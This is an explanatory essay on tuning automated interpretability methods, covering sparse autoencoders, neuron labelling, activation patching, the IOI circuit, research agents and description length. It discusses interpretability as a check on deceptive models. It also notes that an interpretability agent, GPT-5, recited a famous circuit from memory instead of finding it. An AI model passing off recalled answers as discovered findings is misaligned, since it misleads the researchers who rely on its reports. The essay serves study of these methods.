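# Can automated interpretability be tuned without knowing in advance what it should detect?

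## What automated interpretability does and where it has to be tuned

Automated interpretability uses algorithms or AI models to find, describe or test the internal workings of a neural network with little human labour. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations produce a network's behaviour. Developers design the training process from which a network's capabilities emerge, but, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out, they almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Researchers first studied these mechanisms by hand, one component at a time, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

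In automated interpretability, an investigator splits a network into parts, describes what each part does, scores the descriptions against the network's real activity, and then finds the parts that together perform some task. More recently, investigators have let a language model run the whole process. Every step has settings that somebody must choose, such as a size, a cut-off or a set of example texts. Tuning means choosing settings that make the method work well by some standard, but it is hard to say what the standard should be when nobody yet knows what the method ought to find.

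### Splitting the network into parts

The obvious parts of a network are its neurons, the single units whose numerical outputs (activations) change with the input. But investigators want to find features, which are properties of the input or of the model's computation that the network represents internally. A feature is often represented as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. Dividing a network into neurons doesn't separate its features, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

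The leading response to this problem is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Those units are its latents, and the hope is that each latent corresponds to one feature. An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activations x that the model produces at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) and turns them into a longer list of latent activations z. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. In its basic form, training minimises this quantity, averaged over a large number of tokens:

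L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ |zᵢ|, where x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here x is a vector of n numbers, where n is the width of the layer, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The index i runs over the latents from 1 to m, the dictionary size, which is usually several times n. Latent i has an activation zᵢ and a direction dᵢ, which the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to zᵢ; b is a constant offset. The first term, the squared reconstruction error, sums the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. When λ is zero, the use of latents is not penalized. As λ rises, the SAE has to reconstruct x from fewer latents, which makes the reconstruction worse. (Implementers also hold the length of each dᵢ fixed, since training could otherwise reduce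 the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ.) Some variants replace the penalty with a fixed number of latents that may be active at once.

The formula is a target-free objective, a score that anyone can compute without specifying which features the SAE should find. A person still has to choose m, λ, the layer and the training text, because the formula cannot determine them. Comparing the loss at two values of λ is meaningless, because λ is part of the loss.

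These choices have large effects. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's language modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but at the extreme it assigns one latent to each data point, which explains nothing. The training text matters too. SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had good latents for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on general web-style text generally lacked them, a difference researchers could notice only by looking for refusal.

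An investigator who already has a concept in mind can skip the decomposition and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the concept is present in the input. To build one, the investigator collects and labels texts with and without the concept, records the model's activations on them and fits the classifier. A linear classifier also gives a direction for the concept. The main thing to tune is the labelled data. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes find only concepts that somebody was already looking for. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the concept, since the probe may have picked up a mere correlation.

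### Describing the parts and scoring the descriptions

A neuron or latent comes without a label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, showed how to produce labels in bulk. They worked at OpenAI and studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the help of the much larger GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure, which has three steps:

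1. Explain. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 received texts of this kind together with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate. GPT-4, now with only the description and a piece of text, predicted how active the neuron would be on each token.
3. Score. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron.

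The third step also requires choosing which texts to score on. A neuron is inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes the texts that activate the neuron most with random ones. They considered a causal test the better standard. It overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's output shifts, as a fraction of the shift caused by overwriting them with the neuron's average. The ablation score is one minus that fraction, so a perfect simulation scores 1 and a simulation no better than the average scores 0. Because this test takes a lot of compute, they mostly relied on the correlation. The paper's statement of contributions credits two team members with the many experiments that settled the prompts and scoring parameters, so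 the first large demonstration of the method involved a good deal of tuning.

OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. A high score also did not guarantee a good explanation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether a neuron fired on all and only the inputs that its explanation picked out, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Tuning the procedure on the correlation score alone would therefore have improved a measure only loosely tied to the neuron's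 role in the model.

Later work moved from neurons to SAE latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) presents an open-source pipeline for describing these latents. The pipeline runs a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each latent is active. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description of the latent. A scorer model uses the description to predict which passages activate the latent.

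Paulo and colleagues tested several of the settings on more than 500 latents. Giving the explainer more examples raised the scores slightly. Using a larger explainer also raised them, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than Llama 3.1 70B. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made the explainer cost more to run without significantly improving the results. The choice of passages mattered more. When the explainer saw only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote concise descriptions that failed on the weaker ones. Passages drawn evenly from all levels of activation led to descriptions that covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

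They also replaced the simulation step with five scores that take less compute. In "detection", the scorer judges whole passages. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the tokens marked within a passage are the right ones. "Surprisal" measures how much the description helps a language model predict the passage, and "embedding" compares numerical summaries of the description and the passage. "Intervention" turns a latent up and measures how strongly the model's resulting text points to the description. When people rated 81 of the descriptions, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (rank correlation 0.69), then with simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59), and only weakly with surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32).

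Paulo and colleagues propose using such scores to tune the pipeline. This is tuning without a target in the sense that nobody has to say beforehand what a latent should mean. But the score also has settings. The authors note that if they had scored descriptions only on strong passages, they would have missed the weakness of descriptions written from the strongest passages. Some latents also look meaningless on one score but interpretable on another. For example, one latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it, but turning it up makes the model write words related to reputation. Latents that did badly on fuzzing had a slight tendency to do better on intervention.

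### Finding the parts that serve a task

Labels for single parts don't show how the parts work together. A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out a particular task. The standard way to look for one is activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and watching the output. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it with two prompts and three runs. The first run takes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and stores the activations. The second takes "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one stored from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If nothing changes,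 the information is elsewhere. In practice, researchers repeat this test across the whole model.

An automated search also needs a threshold. Algorithms such as Automated Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) prune a model by removing connections whose effect on a task falls below the threshold. A person chooses both the task and the threshold. A threshold that is too low leaves a large circuit with many irrelevant parts, and one that is too high removes parts of the mechanism.

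The usual test case is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced largely by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The circuit comprises 26 of these heads in seven classes. Three classes form the main mechanism: duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this to steer later heads away from "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers push against the right answer, and backup name movers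 take over when researchers disable the regular ones. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, which averages 3.56 in the full model. When they replaced the activations of attention heads outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of that gap. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's outputs when everything outside it is replaced.

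Later methods try to recover the IOI circuit, but it is an imperfect reference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, and found some that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect. They left the model's other main components, the multilayer perceptrons, largely unexamined. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the IOI task, partly because success is easy to score and a published circuit is available for comparison. GPT-2 Small got 79.7% of that study's prompts right. Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name to the other name in the sentence in 99.3% of cases, but this is a more lenient test than naming the right word outright.

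How much of a circuit an experiment reveals depends on the comparison prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which they all share, so the heads that detect repetition would have looked less important than they are. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) work through further variants of the sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives away a bottle of milk. If the giver becomes Mary, patching traces where the model holds the indirect object's name and position, and if the giver becomes Alice, so that no name repeats, it traces the components that respond to the repetition. Patching can reveal only the components that deal with the difference between the prompts, which the investigator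 chooses.

The direction of the patch also affects which components the investigator finds. Suppose that component C works only if both A and B do. Corrupting either A or B in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so the investigator finds both, but restoring only one of them in a corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one works, but corrupting A has no effect because B takes over, much as backup name movers take over from the regular ones. The choice of measure also affects the results. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability. When measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most, but they warn that a patch that merely damages the model can also raise it.

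### Letting an agent run the loop

A research agent is a language model that designs and runs interpretability experiments and revises its hypotheses by itself. An early example is MAIA, a system for image models that Atkinson and Feucht describe. To answer a question such as what a neuron responds to, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that can read images) could retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new ones, edit them to test a guess, and log the result before the next experiment. Human judges compared descriptions of artificial neurons whose correct labels the researchers knew. They clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

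An agent takes over many of the choices described so far, such as which examples to look at and which comparison to run. Its designers still choose its tools, its instructions and the cases on which they judge it. Famous cases are poor tests because an agent could report the right circuit from its model's memory without having found it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, simply asked about the IOI circuit, describes the name mover and S-inhibition heads from memory.

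### What somebody may know beforehand

"Knowing what to detect" can mean knowing a feature, a behaviour, or the computation behind a behaviour. Someone who trains a probe for French text knows the feature. Wang and colleagues knew from the start that GPT-2 Small completes IOI sentences correctly, but they needed a long series of experiments to work out the computation behind this. Knowing one of the three does not mean knowing the others. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained to do modular addition. Researchers knew the behaviour, but only afterwards understood that the network used a method based on Fourier transforms. A probe can also succeed on a feature that plays no part in any behaviour. Circuit discovery needs a known behaviour and SAE training needs none of the three, so the question of tuning without a target differs for each method.

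The distinction between tuning, testing and trusting a method also matters. A researcher tunes ACDC by adjusting its threshold until it returns the 26 IOI heads, and tests it by running it with that threshold on another circuit that played no part in the adjustment. Trusting it means relying on its output where no published circuit exists, for example to decide whether a model is safe to release. A known target can help with tuning and testing, but safety work mostly needs methods that can be trusted without one.

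Researchers raised concerns about automated interpretability before most of its methods existed. In November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published a summary of discussions among researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Conjecture. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) predicted that models would soon take over the labelling of neurons, which Bills and colleagues demonstrated six months later. It argued that this would make theory more important, because researchers would need to be sure that their automated analyses had no systematic blind spots. Its example was that automatic labelling of polysemantic neurons will yield polysemantic labels. Suppose a neuron responds to dates and recipes. The label "dates and recipes" may predict its activations very well and earn a high score. A researcher who tunes the labelling step on that score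 will get no sign that the mistake came earlier, in treating the neuron as the thing to label.

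## The case for defining targets first in small models

Researchers would notice this mistake in a network whose features they already knew. They could see that "dates" and "recipes" were two features sharing one neuron, and they would change the method instead of accepting its high score. This is the basic argument for first defining the targets, which are the features, behaviours or computations that a method should detect. Researchers identify them in small or thoroughly studied models, tune their automated methods on those models, and only then run the methods on models that nobody understands.

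The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives the fullest version of this argument in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts published around New Year 2023. Nanda argues that researchers easily deceive themselves, because a model contains a huge number of possible circuits and the field has no agreed standard of evidence. He is sceptical of any claim about a network's internals, and more so of any technique that is supposed to work everywhere without human judgement. He thinks the field lacks circuits that people understand well enough to see how a technique performs on them and what it misses.

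Nanda calls automation a vital goal, and the dispute is over what has to come first. He guesses that people will come to understand superhuman systems by gradually handing the work over to weaker AI systems, while making sure they understand those systems too.

### From known circuits to unknown ones

Nanda proposes to use understood circuits as "training data" for techniques that scale. His proposal amounts to a loop:

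1. Researchers work out a circuit by hand, in as much detail as they can.
2. They develop a cheaper technique and adjust it until it recovers that circuit.
3. They run the technique on other models or tasks to search for new circuits.
4. They study each new circuit by hand until they understand it as fully as possible.
5. They correct the technique where it went wrong, and add the new circuits to the stock of known ones.

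Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text, are the clearest example. If "Lake Balaton" occurs early in a text and "Lake" occurs again, an induction head helps the model predict "Balaton". The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At each position, a previous token head records the preceding token. The induction head in a later layer then attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position to the output. Researchers first found this mechanism in two-layer transformers with attention heads but no multilayer perceptrons.

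The attention pattern of these heads is distinctive enough to serve as an automatic detector. The researcher feeds the model n random tokens and then the same n tokens again. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so the model can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first. The token at position t in the second copy also stands at position t − n in the first. An induction head should attend to the token after that one, at t − n + 1. The detector averages this attention for each head h:

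score(h) = (1/n) · Σₜ Aₕ(t, t − n + 1), with t running from n + 1 to 2n

Aₕ(t, s) is the share of the head's attention, between 0 and 1, that goes from position t to position s. The same text also reveals previous token heads, which attend to t − 1, and duplicate token heads, which attend to t − n. Nanda used identical code to map the induction heads of 40 models, and reports that they occur in every model he and his colleagues had looked at. *200 COP in MI*, the post in his series on how circuits form during training, contrasts his own work on modular addition with this research on induction heads, which was meant to show that the result held across many real models.

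A known circuit can also test quite different tools. Induction heads use a two-step mechanism that can exist in a two-layer model but not in a one-layer model. Nanda therefore suggests that anyone building a tool to find differences between models should first check whether it picks out induction heads when comparing a one-layer model with a two-layer one.

This detector finds a known kind of head with very little compute, but someone has to decide how high a score must be before a head counts as an induction head. The score also doesn't identify the mechanism a head uses, because it measures only where the head attends, and two mechanisms can make a head attend to the same place. Some induction heads match tokens in the way described above. Others appear to work out the position of the earlier occurrence and move on by one, which Nanda calls pointer arithmetic. He lists finding an automatic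 way to tell them apart as an open problem.

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small shows a second turn of the loop. Nanda says that knowing about induction heads helped researchers untangle the circuit. He proposes that others build detectors for its remaining parts, such as the name mover and S-inhibition heads, and collect the scores of every head in many models in a kind of wiki. In the first turn, researchers working on small models had devised composition scores, which use the weights of two heads to estimate how strongly one feeds into the other. Nanda says these scores seem to work badly on the IOI circuit, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. The loop should expose this kind of failure, and researchers could notice it only because they had worked out the circuit by other means.

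The fourth step is harder than it looks in the list. One way to test whether we understand a circuit is to use it to predict something new. The IOI circuit identifies the right name as the one that occurs only once, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeated the right name. GPT-2 Small then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. They concede that they could have found such examples without knowing the circuit, with more trial and error.

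One of the circuit's discoverers later tested it with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. About 50% of the logit difference remained, compared with 87% in the original test. In a version that preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, 22% remained. A method tuned to reproduce this circuit exactly would also reproduce any errors in the explanation.

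Checking by hand also reveals only the false circuits a technique returns, not the real ones it misses. Researchers can count misses only where they already know the full answer, which takes them back to the first step. They also need a behaviour to start from. One reader of the series complained that the IOI task had a clear error signal, but that without a particular capability to study he had nothing to measure, and that a list of known capabilities would restrict him to those. Nanda advised him to browse the texts that activate individual neurons, or to look for tokens that the model predicts much better than a simpler model does, until he found a task the model could perform fairly consistently. This widens the search, but the investigator still has to choose a behaviour before looking for its circuit.

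### The argument for delaying automation

Nanda warns newcomers against premature optimisation, where they dismiss labour-intensive work and go straight to techniques that obviously scale. He argues that if they skip the stage of really understanding something, they can easily, without noticing, produce techniques that don't work. He also thinks it is a mistake to discard a promising approach for fear that it won't scale. He advises starting with a concrete example of the behaviour of interest, understanding it, then looking for faster ways to reach the same understanding and continually testing them on that example.

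In the IOI study, for example, Wang and colleagues first averaged activations over ordinary IOI sentences, and later over sentences that contain three unrelated names. With the ordinary sentences, they found that replacing the induction and duplicate token heads had little effect. An automated search with the original setting would probably have left out both kinds of head, and nothing in its output would have pointed to the choice of sentences as the cause.

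Using several methods does not necessarily help, because they may share a weakness. For example, a method that ranks heads by how much removing them harms performance will underrate the name movers, because backup heads take over when they are removed. Nanda notes that activation patching may fail in similar ways to removal, while looking at the texts that most strongly activate a component probably fails in other ways. Researchers can learn which methods fail together by running them all on a circuit they already understand.

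In early 2023 Nanda counted about three well-understood circuits in real language models. He thought it plausible that the field shouldn't focus too hard on automated or scalable techniques until it had at least 20 diverse examples. The number 20 was a guess, but three circuits are too few to test a method reliably. Suppose researchers tune a method, then try it on k fresh circuits drawn at random from those they care about, and it succeeds every time. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with this result is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is 63% for k = 3 and 14% for k = 20. In practice these rates would be higher, because researchers would need some of the circuits for tuning and couldn't reuse them for testing.

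The main weakness of this calculation is its assumption that the circuits are drawn at random. Twenty variations on the IOI task would be much less informative than twenty unrelated circuits, which is presumably why Nanda asked for diverse ones. Waiting for manual work also has a drawback, because the work is slow and developers meanwhile train and release models that nobody has examined.

Bills and colleagues did not wait, and published their neuron labels within months. Most of the labels scored poorly, which fits Nanda's warning, but this early attempt also taught the field that neurons were a bad unit to label. Nanda's priorities have since changed. By September 2025 he recommended work on automated interpretability because language models had become good at it, not because researchers had understood a certain number of circuits. His team has also moved from ambitious reverse engineering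 to tasks with testable results, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

### Three kinds of checkable model

If manual analysis of real language models yields only a few circuits, researchers can look for models whose features or circuits are easier to identify. Conjecture describes three ways to obtain such models. They differ in which part of the ground truth (the features or circuit known to be in the model) they supply.

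A simple model trained on a simple task is the most natural option. A small network that learns to do one thing has probably learned a cleaner algorithm than a large one that does many. Conjecture's examples are Anthropic's toy models of superposition and Nanda's work with Tom Lieberum on small networks that learn arithmetic. Researchers know the task, the training data and usually the best possible solution, but they have to analyze the network to find out which algorithm it learned, so the ground truth is only as reliable as that analysis. The Fourier method for modular addition, for example, surprised Nanda.

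Compiling a network from a program avoids that difficulty. The researcher writes a program and uses a compiler such as Tracr to convert it into weights, so the algorithm is known before the analysis starts. Conjecture compares this to practising reverse engineering on software, where a student can write code, compile it, and try to recover it from the compiled file. But a compiler does not produce weights the way training does, so a method may succeed on compiled weights because they are unusually tidy.

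The third option, a network without superposition, would supply the features. Anthropic's researchers argued that such a network would be useful for studying superposition even if avoiding it greatly hurt performance. Researchers could read off the features directly, then look for the same ones in an ordinary model, where they overlap. This would help most with tuning sparse autoencoders, because researchers could then check whether the latents match the features. Knowing the features would still not explain how the network computes with them. A network that performs much worse also may not represent the same features as the model of interest.

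Conjecture also recommends that researchers agree on a few ordinary networks and study them in depth, as biologists do with fruit flies and mice. These networks should be open, exist in several copies trained from different random starting points, and come with a full record of their training. Having several copies helps with tuning because a setting that works on only one may depend on chance features of that copy's training. Stanford researchers had released five such copies each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. Nanda suggests studying a circuit in one model and then trying the technique on other models in the family. Conjecture acknowledges that the networks that are easiest to interpret tend not to be the ones that companies use.

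### The streetlight objection

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI study, coined the term "streetlight interpretability" for work on models or behaviours that seem easy to interpret. The term comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wang and colleagues applied it to their own study. They chose the IOI task largely because it is clearly defined and algorithmic, and thought it was probably unrepresentative both of how hard interpretability is and of the behaviours people might want to understand. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues raised the same concern, that researchers who pick tasks because they are easy to study can be misled about other tasks.

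The objection is serious because easy tasks may differ from others in exactly the properties researchers tune their methods to. An algorithmic task needs discrete steps, so a few components are likely to produce most of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that most language model behaviours instead come from many correlations and rules of thumb, spread over many components. If one behaviour depends on five components that each contribute 20% of the effect, and another depends on 200 that each contribute 0.5%, a search that discards components contributing less than 2% will find all of the first circuit and none of the second. Tuning the threshold on more circuits of the first kind would not reveal the problem.

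Even on the IOI task, the logit difference varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40%, which Wang and colleagues could not explain. They suspect that the model uses slightly different circuits for different sentence patterns, and that the circuit they found is the one most active on average.

How much this matters depends on the internal structure of large models, which Conjecture reports that interpretability researchers disagreed about. At one extreme, networks would consist of clearly identifiable features and circuits. At the other, they would contain only dense compressed correlations that no list of human concepts can capture. Most researchers expected large transformers to lie in between. The closer they are to the first extreme, the more we can expect a method tuned on small models to carry over.

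Defenders of the approach reasonably reply that failing on an easy case is still informative. If a method cannot find a head that it should find in a two-layer model, there is little reason to trust it on a model with a hundred layers. Such tests take little time and compute, and they can eliminate a bad method before anyone devotes much more to it. But the small model must contain the kind of structure that the method is designed for. A compiled network, for example, may give each feature its own dimension, so poor results there would be weak evidence against a method designed to separate overlapping features.

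Researchers can also measure how well findings from small models hold in larger ones. Nanda proposes training a tiny transformer on an artificial version of the IOI task, working out its solution, and comparing that with the circuit in GPT-2 Small. He expects the results to vary. Induction heads carried over from two-layer models to everything he examined, but he guesses the Fourier method for modular addition will not turn up in other problems. He thinks the lessons of small language models generalise well enough to justify significant work, provided people keep checking that they do. He admits that some techniques that work well in small models work less well in larger ones.

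Success on easy cases is much weaker evidence than failure. A method that succeeds can find the kinds of structure it was tested on, in models about as tidy as the test models, but it may still miss a behaviour spread thinly over many components or a kind of representation that nobody thought to include in the tests. Conjecture gives the example of networks that store different features in the same direction and distinguish them by magnitude. A researcher who had tuned a method only on features with separate directions might examine such a network, find nothing alarming, and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

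## The case for methods that are given no target

A researcher who tests a method only on known kinds of feature cannot learn how it handles other kinds. Searches have the same limit. A probe, for example, needs labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. Sharkey and colleagues describe Contrast-Consistent Search as an attempt to relax this requirement. It looks for a direction that separates positive from negative propositions by requiring their probabilities to be consistent. But it still needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases, so somebody has to choose the kind of contrast beforehand.

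Networks also rely on concepts that people would not think to list. Image models depend more on texture than people do, and may recognise an elephant by its hide rather than its shape. Some have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The mismatch between a model's concepts and people's is probably larger where models do things that people can't, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence.

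With a target-free method, the investigator first splits the network into parts using a general objective, such as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty, and only then tries to work out what each part means. The method can therefore find concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

### Enumerative safety

The most ambitious use of this approach is enumerative safety, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes as a dream of the field. The goal is to explain a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guarantee that the model won't do dangerous things such as deceive people.

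A guarantee that a model will never do something requires a complete list of its features, because it is a claim about everything inside the model. Probes for particular features cannot establish it, however many there are. With a full list, investigators could check every entry against a rule. The rule would have to concern how the model uses a feature, for example that no deception feature feeds into the circuits that write answers to the model's operators. It could not simply forbid deception features, because a model has to represent deception to understand novels or fraud trials. Investigators would still have to choose the rule, but they could do so after reading the list, and might find entries that nobody had thought to forbid.

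Nobody has produced such a list for a large model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, suggests that fully separating the activations of the largest models may take SAEs with tens to hundreds of millions of features. People could not read that many descriptions, so AI models would have to write and check them. With 100 million features, an error rate of one in a thousand would leave 100,000 wrong labels. Rare features are even harder to label. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues records activations over 10 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would provide about one example.

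A rule about how features are used also requires a reliable map of the connections between them. When features share dimensions, some of the weights between them exist only because the features overlap, and the model would perform better without them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the whole model.

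Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more modest goal than listing and describing everything. Investigators would flag the cases in which a model acts for abnormal reasons, even if they couldn't say what those reasons were. Sharkey and colleagues note that this still requires confidence about what counts as a single mechanism, and that SAEs identify active latents rather than active mechanisms.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

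In 2025, SAEs did worse than simpler methods in two large comparisons, and Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. It distinguishes tasks in which the concept is an input, such as "Does this text mention dogs?", from tasks in which it is an output, such as "What concepts predict engagement with news headlines?"

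The negative results all concern concepts that the researchers specified. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B did no better than classifiers trained on the model's activations, even when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than increasing a latent's activation at making a model's answers include a given concept. Peng and colleagues find these results unsurprising because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activations it approximates, and because developers train language models to follow instructions.

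The position paper's main positive cases start with a question and look for concepts that answer it. In earlier work, Movva, one of the paper's lead authors, and colleagues studied what makes news headlines attract readers. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe those latents, using the descriptions as hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or direct prompting did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

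In the other main case, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Using a tool closely related to the SAE, they found that features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active as soon as the first line ended. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before writing the second line, and they confirmed it by intervening on the features. When the model added 36 and 59, they found one feature for sums ending in 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50. It would have been hard to guess beforehand that the model adds this way and build a probe for it.

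Peng and colleagues also cite work more directly relevant to safety. Movva and others applied SAEs to the kind of data developers use to train chatbots, looking for features of chatbot answers that predict which answer people prefer. In some of this data, people tended to prefer toxic answers and to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

The distinction fits most of this evidence, but "unknown" has a narrow meaning here. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't name it as the answer to a question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks. In every positive case, the researchers also knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and had something to select features by, such as engagement figures, people's preferences or a particular sum. An auditor who fears a danger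 that nobody has described has no such variable for narrowing down thousands of latents.

The distinction also doesn't completely separate failures from successes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge newer work in which SAEs did well with known concepts, and say they don't mean to rule out that use. Sharkey and colleagues mention an SAE latent that was more accurate than the official labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The headline study compared SAEs with several alternatives, but the interventions in the rhyming study show only that the features affected the output, not that a different method would have missed them.

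Peng and colleagues also have an answer to the worry that latents are unreliable. Once researchers have used an SAE to find a candidate concept, they can label the data for it directly and no longer need the latent. If the concept doesn't predict engagement, they have wasted one test. This protects them from false discoveries but not from missed ones. If an SAE has no good latent for refusing harmful requests, researchers won't find refusal by checking its other latents.

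### Description length as a standard

Even if SAEs are the right tool for discovery, somebody has to choose their settings, such as the dictionary size m and the sparsity weight λ. The principle of minimum description length offers a way to choose without naming a target. It says to prefer the explanation that shortens the total message needed to convey the data, counting both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained:

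L(data) = L(explanation) + L(data given the explanation)

All lengths are in bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to SAEs by imagining that someone wants to send a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. The cost of the decoder is fixed, so with enough data the second part makes up most of the message. If k latents are active and each activation takes B bits, the message for one token needs at most about

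k · (B + log₂ m) bits.

The term log₂ m is the number of bits needed to identify one of the m latents. Making the code sparser lowers k but usually requires a larger dictionary, so identifying each latent takes more bits. An open-source SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active at a time. At 7 bits per activation, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits.

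The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent is ever active, so a score that rewarded sparsity alone would rank this dictionary first, although it explains nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues say it needs 13,993 bits, but this seems to be a mistake, since their own formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than the SAE needs. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, which preserves 93% of the variation in the activations while the two extremes preserve all of it. On the other hand, it leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, and the one-latent-per-text dictionary would need an astronomical number of them.

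Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities, all with the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments that could belong to almost any digit, while very wide, sparse ones learned near copies of whole digits. The SAEs with the shortest description length fell in between, and their latents resembled pen strokes that different digits share. The researchers selected both width and sparsity by minimizing description length, without specifying strokes as a target.

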